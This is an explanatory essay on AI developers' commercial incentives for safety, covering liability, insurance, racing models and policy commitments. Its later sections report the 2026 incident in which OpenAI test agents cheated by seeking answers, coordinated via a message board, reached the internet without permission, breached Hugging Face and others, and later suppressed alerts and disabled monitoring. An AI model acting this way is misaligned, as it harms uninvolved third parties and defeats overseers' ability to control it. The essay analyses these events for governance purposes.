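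Companies that can't pay in full for the harm they cause also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the company with $30,000 buys cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium pays for losses it would otherwise have left to the victims. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads to the ideal level of care if insurers can observe how careful each company is and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, an insured company has no reason to take any care.

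In the $100 billion example, a fully insured developer whose premium didn't depend on its behaviour would spend nothing on safety. The risk would stay at 10 percent, so the insurer would have to charge $10 billion. If the insurer could fully observe the developer's behaviour, the developer would pay $315 million: $265 million for safety and $50 million for the premium. The developer would save nearly $10 billion by letting the insurer look, so compulsory insurance could be a powerful way to open AI companies to outside inspection.

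The insurer might not understand what it saw. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check safety devices, but that how well a power company trains its operators is harder to check. Low-level analysis is more like operator training. An insurer can confirm that a developer employs 50 interpretability researchers, but it would have to study their results, and probably repeat some of their work, to know whether they looked in the right places.

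Insurers would also need enough money to pay claims. According to Noema, damages for a million deaths would exceed the coverage of any plausible policy. AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds for risks that ordinary insurance can't handle. Investors who buy these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds could raise much more capital, but the interest rate rewards careful developers only if investors can tell them from careless ones.

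A government could instead require developers to hold enough assets to cover the harm they might do. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) says that such rules may undesirably keep out companies with few assets. In AI, a high enough requirement would leave only a few very large companies in the industry.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. The bankrupt company would pay no more than before, so the scheme relies on its rivals to monitor and pressure it. They are better qualified to do this than a court or an insurer. But a developer would be reluctant to show its weights and training methods to the companies most able to copy them.

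### Why a tax on harm may not work

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) consider a single developer that can test a model on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it widely, and ask what happens when the developer is more optimistic about the model than everyone else. Users pay less for a model that they expect to harm them, so the developer bears some of that risk through a lower price. The price doesn't reflect harm to others, which affects the developer only as a member of the public.

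Even a tax equal to all the damage the model does won't fix the developer's decision, because the developer underestimates what it will owe. In the $100 billion example, a developer that bears all the harm but thinks disaster is 20 times less likely than it is will spend $115 million, the same as if it bore only 5 percent of it. The government could instead charge for the expected damage in advance. But it doesn't know what the developer believes, and Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax may lead to too much experimenting on the public.

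One recommended policy has two stages. First, the regulator either approves the model or requires a trial and decides how many users should take part. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to permit a full release or withdraw the model. This policy gives the best outcome for society in an analysis that assumes the results of a successful trial become public. An AI developer usually runs its own tests and chooses what to publish, so a regulator following this policy would need a way to get the results and check them.

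Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives a more general way to choose between liability and regulation, based on how much companies and the authorities know about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. For AI, the first consideration favours liability, since developers know far more than governments. The second favours regulation for the largest harms, which developers may be unable to pay for, and the third favours it for the least traceable harms, over which victims may not sue. The gap in knowledge is the main argument against regulation on this list, and a public body with good access to models would narrow it.

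### Safety knowledge that rivals can copy

Raising s would still leave a problem with research. If one developer finds and publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, every other developer can use it without paying. Economists call such a method a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for others and it's hard to keep anyone from using it. Companies tend to produce too little of such goods because they can't charge everyone who benefits.

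Suppose a new method of analysis would cost $60 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million. The industry would save $100 million in total, but no single developer would spend $60 million to save $20 million, even if each had to pay for all the harm its own models caused. This helps explain why Amodei recalled early interpretability work as having no commercial value.

A developer could keep the method secret and use it as a selling point. That gives it more reason to invest, but leaves the other four developers' models as dangerous as before. Developers have even more reason to keep a discovery secret when it is embarrassing. If a developer finds that a common training technique makes models deceptive, publishing the finding could save its rivals from the same mistake, but it would also reveal to customers that the developer's own model has the fault, and perhaps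 invite lawsuits.

The usual remedy for a shortage of research is public funding, which doesn't require a government to inspect anyone's models. So this argument supports public funding more directly than it supports public oversight. The exception is knowledge that comes only from examining the most advanced models, such as which faults recur across companies. A public body with access to several developers' models could notice such a fault and warn all of those developers without saying whose models had it.

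Leigh also describes reducing extinction risk as a global public good. If one country pays for safety research, every other country benefits, so governments, like companies, are tempted to leave the work to each other.

### Who pays in a supply chain

Many developers sell access to their models to other businesses, which build products on top of them, but most of these arguments treat developers as if they sold directly to the public. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out who would pay for safety in such a supply chain. In the paper's example, competing travel agencies use the same company's model to run their chatbots. A chatbot might damage its agency's reputation by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

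In Tsoy's model the companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider of the model decides how much to spend on making it safer, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Tsoy assumes that only the agencies bear the losses when something goes wrong. The provider is not liable and loses no reputation, because it doesn't fully control how the agencies use the model. It still has a reason to invest in safety, since the agencies will pay more for a safer model. This supports the commercial case for safety, as a company can profit from preventing accidents that it would never have to pay for. Tsoy reports similar results if the provider is liable.

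But the provider may invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of its safety work and shares the gains with the agencies through the negotiated fee. The agencies would pay for more safety work as a group, but each negotiates separately. Suppose the provider keeps half the gains through a subscription fee, and the benefit of its data to each agency is proportional to the square root of the amount. By Tsoy's formulas, while the agencies are also doing some safety work themselves, the provider will collect about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit.

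The agencies, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. When one of them makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it takes customers from the others, so part of its gain is a loss for its rivals. With five agencies selling fairly similar services, under Tsoy's formulas, their target can be about 50 percent above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

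In the same example, the agencies aim for slightly too little safety once the benefit of lower prices to customers is included. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best level of safety for the public could be a good deal higher.

Tsoy then adds minimum standards set by the government. A standard for the agencies' finished products has no effect if it is below what the agencies already do. A higher one makes them do more, and the provider does at least as much as before. If the standard applies to the provider instead, the agencies cut back on their own work, but never by enough to make the products less safe. A moderate standard for the provider can even raise the industry's profit, because it gets the agencies the extra safety they couldn't agree to pay for. A very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

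Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training data. Paying businesses notice these errors and want them fixed, so commercial incentives should work fairly well here. Tsoy still finds that the developer under-invests, which counts against the view that those incentives are enough. But the results don't show how much developers under-invest in preventing harms such as a cyberattack on a hospital that has never bought the model.

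### When a weak standard makes things worse

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a provider and a business that adapts the provider's model, which share the revenue from the finished product. Revenue rises with safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version, if the two split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety and the product reaches 0.50.

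Suppose the government requires a safety level of 0.49, but only from the business that adapts the model. The provider stops spending on safety because it knows the business must meet the standard anyway. The business does all the safety work, stops at the legal minimum, and makes almost no profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the standard. By the same formulas, a standard of 0.40 would do more damage.

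| Standard | Safety the provider adds | Safety of the finished product | Provider's profit | Business's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40, business only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49, business only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the provider and 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row shows what can happen when the government regulates both companies. Safety doubles, and both make more money than without regulation. They couldn't have reached this result by agreement, because once the provider had done its share, the business would have saved money by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

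Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy doesn't find that weak standards backfire, and attributes the difference to their model, which simplifies costs and leaves out competition between businesses. Neither paper tests its predictions against real companies, so it's hard to say which is closer to the truth. Both give reasons to regulate the developer directly. Laufer and colleagues show that regulating only the businesses can let the developer do less about safety, and Tsoy shows that the developer may spend too little on safety even when every business using its model wants more.

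Both papers also assume that the regulator can tell whether a company has met the standard. Tsoy assumes a well-designed audit backed by large enough fines, and measures safety by the amount of useful training data. In practice, a developer could collect a million safety examples that taught its model very little, and a regulator that only counted them would pass the model. Someone would have to examine the model itself to find out whether it was any safer.

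## Does competition strengthen or weaken the incentive to look for dangers?

Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm its models did might cut its safety work short if a rival were about to launch first, because continuing would mean losing customers as well as spending money. But competition can also strengthen the incentive to look for dangers, because a developer can take customers from its rivals by selling a more reliable model.

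### Why careful companies might cut corners

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that customers, lawsuits and regulators give AI companies reasons to be careful, as they do other companies. But they think these reasons are weaker in AI, and that competition can weaken them further. Safety work uses time and staff that a company could spend on launching sooner. The first company to launch may win customers who find it inconvenient to switch later, and get first pick of scarce researchers, data and hardware. If one company speeds up by testing less, its rivals expect to fall behind, so they have a reason to test less too. If they all do so, their relative positions stay much the same, but their products are more dangerous.

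This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. The table gives one developer's profit in an invented example where two developers each choose whether to test a model thoroughly or rush it out.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer rushes | $12 billion | $4 billion |

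The developer makes $2 billion more by rushing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and make $4 billion each. They would have made $10 billion each if both had been careful.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

- Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Companies gain a lot if they are all careful.
- A company that is careful alone loses little.
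- A company that is careless alone gains little.
- Companies lose a lot if they are all careless.

In the table, a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by rushing. But suppose customers or courts punished a company that rushed alone, so that it made $9 billion instead of $12 billion. The developer would then do better by being careful, as long as it thought the chance of its rival being careful too was more than two-thirds.

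Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive enough to keep standards acceptable. Their argument also assumes that launching first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledge that this may not be true of AI. A company that launches later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

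### How a race could raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how much danger a race could add. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

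A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose the enmity is 1, the maximum ability is 2, and nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If there are five equally safe teams, each has a 20 percent chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. It also raises the risk of disaster by one point in the fifth of cases where it wins, a loss of 0.2 points. The extra chance of winning is worth half a point times the probability that the AI works. Cutting safety therefore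 benefits a team until that probability falls to 40 percent, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster.

With two teams, each wins half the time, so the same cut costs half a point. That is never less than the gain, so both teams choose complete safety. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster at the same enmity and maximum ability:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
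|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's abilities and their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. If every team's ability is public and the enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster.

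Lower enmity always reduces the risk. When five teams compete and none knows any team's ability, including its own, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. Having fewer teams usually helps too, except when ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

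These percentages come from a simplified model and aren't forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and taking more precautions always slows a team down. It has no courts, regulators or customers who might prefer a safer product. Askell and colleagues point out that companies cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, because they can build trust and retaliate against cheats. A single race is therefore probably too pessimistic a model for an industry that releases new AI systems every few months. But if one company could gain a decisive lead, the others might have no later chance to punish it for cheating.

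### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, citing a collective action problem. Earlier versions of its policy on catastrophic risks made this promise unconditionally, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

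Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the race in which every team's ability is public, where the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

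Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In one of the two situations it covers, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a relevant model can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay its own models until it can. But according to the policy, in many cases the company won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

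People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside the company, notes that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on its LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. If rival developers agree, the change has made cooperation harder by reducing their confidence in one another.

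The episode fits the theory, but a company that just wanted to escape an expensive promise could also have blamed its competitors. And the new policy doesn't suggest that Anthropic plans to look less for dangers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds that the company didn't lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it plans to keep central logs of its critical AI development work and use interpretability in its alignment tests. Competition seems to have weakened Anthropic's promise to stop after a bad result more than its willingness to look for bad results.

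### The argument over slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to keep it safe. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he pointed to early signs of AI improving itself and to the recent incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He also asked for exemptions from antitrust law, which could block rival companies from coordinating a slowdown.

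Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". A day later he welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but wrote that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, so a company facing close competition can slow down on its own, at least briefly. A short pause sets a company back much less than the open-ended one that Anthropic had stopped promising.

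Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. That is a good reason to let somebody else set the terms of a slowdown, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

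Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that labs already have a strong incentive to make their models safer because people won't want to use agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He expects trust and alignment to become the most important differences between competing models. He also pointed to the companies' legal liability and to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta hadn't asked its rivals to wait as well.

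If Zuckerberg's account is right, the delay is a counterexample to the idea that no developer will slow down unless its rivals do. But it doesn't show whether Meta would have waited for a danger that its users would never notice. For example, a criminal whose agent helps him break into a hospital's computers wouldn't see a problem, because the agent did what he asked.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He thinks a company should pause if it finds that its product is unsafe and otherwise move as fast as it can, but this works only if the company has looked hard enough for dangers.

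### What buyers would have to see

Zuckerberg and Huang are right that the race model leaves out something important, because its teams can't win customers by being safer. A real business may pay more for a coding agent that doesn't delete its files, and low-level analysis can help a developer build one, so some safety work makes a company more competitive. In Tsoy's model of a supply chain, competition even leads the businesses that adapt an AI model to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit.

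Buyers can reward a safer model only if they can tell that it is safer. Askell and colleagues explain that buyers need to find out, either before they buy or from what happens afterwards, how likely failures are and how much harm they would do. Watching what happens works well for common faults. If one model fails on 5 percent of tasks and another on 2 percent, a business that gives each 1,000 tasks will see about 50 failures from the first and 20 from the second.

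Models are much harder to compare on rare faults. Suppose one model does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 100,000. After 1,000 tasks each, the business has a 90 percent chance of having seen no disaster from the first model and a 99 percent chance of having seen none from the second. The second model is ten times safer, but the business would probably see no difference. Many customers could learn more by pooling their records, but some would have to suffer the disasters first. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting for failures to happen is especially dangerous when they could be catastrophic or irreversible.

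Looking inside the model could in principle reveal a rare fault sooner, but ordinary customers don't usually have the access to do this. Most couldn't use it anyway, just as most airline passengers couldn't judge the software that helps fly the plane. A customer would also need to know which tests the developer ran, what the results were, and whether the developer fixed the faults.

Developers can misjudge their models too, as Askell and colleagues point out, and competition can't correct an overconfident developer until somebody discovers the fault.

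### What public checking could change

A public body that examined every leading developer could give each of them better information about the others. In the version of the invented example where rushing alone earns $9 billion, suppose the developer thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to be careful. It expects to make $6 billion by being careful and $6.5 billion by rushing, so it rushes. If a credible inspector raises that estimate to 90 percent, the developer expects $9.2 billion from being careful and $8.5 billion from rushing, which gives it a commercial reason to finish its tests.

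In its policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that they can all make a good case for safety, but it expects that it will often lack enough information. A public body could supply some of that evidence without showing any developer's weights or training methods to its rivals. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

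The race model suggests that an inspector should be careful about what else it reveals. A developer might be reassured to hear that its rival has tested a model properly, but might hurry if it hears that the rival's next model is nearly as capable as its own. The inspector could confirm that a company had completed its safety work while keeping its technical progress secret. Separating the two would be difficult when the main finding is that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous.

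Reassuring a developer that its rival is careful would also achieve little if carelessness were still profitable. In the original example, a developer that rushes alone earns $12 billion, so one that knows its rival is careful also knows it can profit by rushing. To change that, the inspector's findings would have to lead to lost customers, a fine or a delayed launch for a careless company.

Examining the developers in only one country would also not be enough. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national rules might lead governments to compete for them by offering weaker regulation. A voluntary scheme has a similar weakness, because the developer that refuses to join may be the one its rivals most need to know about.

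## What did the 2026 incidents show about these incentives?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Nobody had told these agents to attack a real company. OpenAI and its critics have since published a lot about what OpenAI knew and when, so the attack is a good case for comparing the theory of developers' incentives with what one developer did.

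### Hugging Face noticed first

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an account on a service that OpenAI didn't name and the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up the test's answers.

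Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described it as the work of an autonomous AI agent system. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own. By OpenAI's account, a security alert on July 19 led to an investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face on July 20. That was nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

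Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk OpenAI gave in August that the company found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had started investigating because of an alert about its own systems, which the agents had also broken into.

### The warnings since May

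OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents, which had been leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | Didn't make sure that the leaders who handled the July outage knew |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
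| July 4 | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | Repaired the service and resumed testing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | Made the connection four days later |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began to stop the tests |

The first of these warnings came about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI had skilled staff and working alarms, but the people who saw the early signs either didn't recognise their importance or didn't get the news to someone who could act on it. This matches the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues had found in developers' safety frameworks.

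OpenAI also held evidence that it hadn't fully analysed. After the attack, it searched the agents' reasoning traces and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors before this search, so the pattern would have been harder to spot in June.

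Another clue was available at the time. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some of them tried increasingly risky methods. Customers generally want an agent that keeps going, and OpenAI later counted GPT-6.1 Astra's reduced "laziness" as an improvement. Commercial pressure can therefore encourage the persistence that caused the damage here, unless the developer also trains the agent to recognise when to stop.

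### Safeguards for customers and for tests

OpenAI gives its released models instructions that restrain them and uses other automated systems to review what they do, but it didn't apply these protections in the test. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

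OpenAI also had a system that checks agents' reasoning traces for misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most staff use of coding agents, but not this test. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI had a reason to remove the restraints. The test was supposed to show what the models could do, so that OpenAI could decide which safeguards they would need after release, and testers learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses to attack anything. This is a much weaker reason for leaving out the monitor, because an alarm that only alerts staff needn't affect the model's performance. Monitoring does use computing power, and OpenAI now spends significantly more on it.

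OpenAI kept its strongest protections for cases where a failure would reach paying customers rather than strangers, as its commercial incentives would lead us to expect. OpenAI said the attack didn't affect customers' data or interrupt its products. Someone who used ChatGPT every day in July would have had no reason to complain or cancel a subscription.

However, the agents harmed OpenAI as well. According to Axios, they gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to prevent that but failed. So OpenAI misjudged the danger, and neglect of harm to others doesn't fully explain the attack.

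### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model involved and moved staff to security and alignment work. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its findings on August 26. OpenAI describes the response as a significant cost that delayed its research. However, it was also preparing for the greater hacking abilities of its next model, Astra, and might have paused for that reason anyway.

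It also now requires monitoring of reasoning traces whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had covered the June 27 alert, whoever wanted to continue the test would have been expected to show that the alarm was false.

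OpenAI published these findings under pressure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised a technical report the day before Delangue made his requests public, but had not said when it would publish it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the report came out about a month later, along with an outside investigation that OpenAI had limited to the events of July 7 to 13.

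A second, shorter pause followed. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1.

### What California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. In the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he makes these allegations:

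- OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.
- It puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them while training and experimenting.
- It told the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.
- It answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

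No court has ruled on these claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial.

OpenAI rejects the accusation of secrecy. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to fix the problem, including by publishing its own and independent reports. OpenAI also says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Detrow and Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI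 agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

Both sides agree that OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards and should have responded earlier, as OpenAI had already written in August. They disagree about whether the attack was foreseeable, whether OpenAI's safety promises were misleading, and how much it still has to disclose.

The penalties available for each violation are small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a court might count many more violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models, and either could cost much more.

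The suit may matter more for what the public learns. The figure of 80 became public in the state's complaint, after OpenAI gave it to a public official who was investigating. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the evidence the two sides exchange before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow adds that this depends on the case not being settled first. A lawsuit is also a slow way to find out about a fault, and this one began four months after the damage.

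California had financial reasons to go easy on the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued OpenAI anyway, but a public body whose budget depends on the companies it examines isn't fully independent of them.

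### Other victims and other developers

California disputes OpenAI's claim that no other incident was as serious. Detrow and Myrow report that the state's complaint describes an OpenAI agent hacking into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. IBTimes UK adds that the models allegedly reached non-public data there. Australia's government and the patients whose records such a portal draws on had even less connection to OpenAI's test than Hugging Face did.

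Pusateri's remark about every major lab has some support. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests one company's public embarrassment may have prompted others to check their old tests, or to disclose what they had already found.

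The developers also seem to share some weaknesses. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. According to TheWrap, Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

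This helps OpenAI's defence, because it's harder to call a company reckless for following its industry's usual practice. But it weakens the commercial argument against public oversight. If only one developer had failed this way, its rivals could have used their better record to win its customers. When several developers share the fault, customers who switch may be no better off, so competition does little to correct it.

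### Did customers punish OpenAI?

OpenAI's revenue apparently kept growing. Press reports put it at over $40 billion a year in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September, though the second figure came from unnamed sources. This growth alone doesn't show that customers were indifferent to the attack.

These figures can't show that, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have earned without the attack. If its annual revenue would otherwise have reached $75 billion, the attack cost it $5 billion a year even though revenue rose. OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September, between the two reports, and sales of a much better model could have offset the loss of many worried customers. Growth of up to 75 percent in under seven weeks is also so fast that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

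A better test would compare customers who had more reason to worry with those who had less. If banks and hospitals cut their spending on OpenAI's models after July while advertising agencies didn't, the attack would be a likely cause. It would also help to know whether customers who left chose a developer with safer tests or just a cheaper model. OpenAI could see some of this in its own accounts, but the public revenue figures don't separate customers this way.

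The attack may even have worked as an advertisement. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought OpenAI's first announcement was more public relations than apology. A business that wants a capable agent could have been impressed by the attack. This is speculation, but the possibility means a developer can't be sure the market will punish a failure that harms somebody else.

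### Did the incentives work?

On a favourable reading, the 2026 incidents showed that commercial incentives can lead a developer to take safety seriously. OpenAI did more than a company that cared only about its next launch would have done. It stopped the tests after one of its own alarms went off, paused valuable training, and spent money on monitoring and isolation, all before any court ordered it to. It then published a detailed account of its mistakes.

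But OpenAI had evidence of the problem from May, and it made its large changes only after the agents had harmed Hugging Face and Hugging Face had said so publicly. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It had the skill to detect the attack with its own AI tools, and its chief executive could meet OpenAI's executives and ask for $100 million worth of help. A small business whose server the agents had used might never have noticed, or might have blamed an ordinary criminal.

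The second reading fits the order of events better, but it isn't certain. OpenAI's alarm on July 19 might have led it to stop the tests even if Hugging Face had said nothing. It is harder to guess whether OpenAI would then have told the public.

An outside checker might have helped even without better technology than OpenAI's. OpenAI already had a monitor that it believes would have given its security team more than a day's warning. Someone with the authority to insist on an answer could have found the gap in June by asking which tests the monitor didn't cover. That person would still have had to think of the question, and nobody with enough authority inside OpenAI seems to have pressed it.

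The Associated Press reported that OpenAI itself disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to the commercial argument, developers will look for and fix this kind of fault. But Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, so the disclosure can't show what the company would have told the public if no government had been asking.

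## What have outside analysts found that developers had missed?

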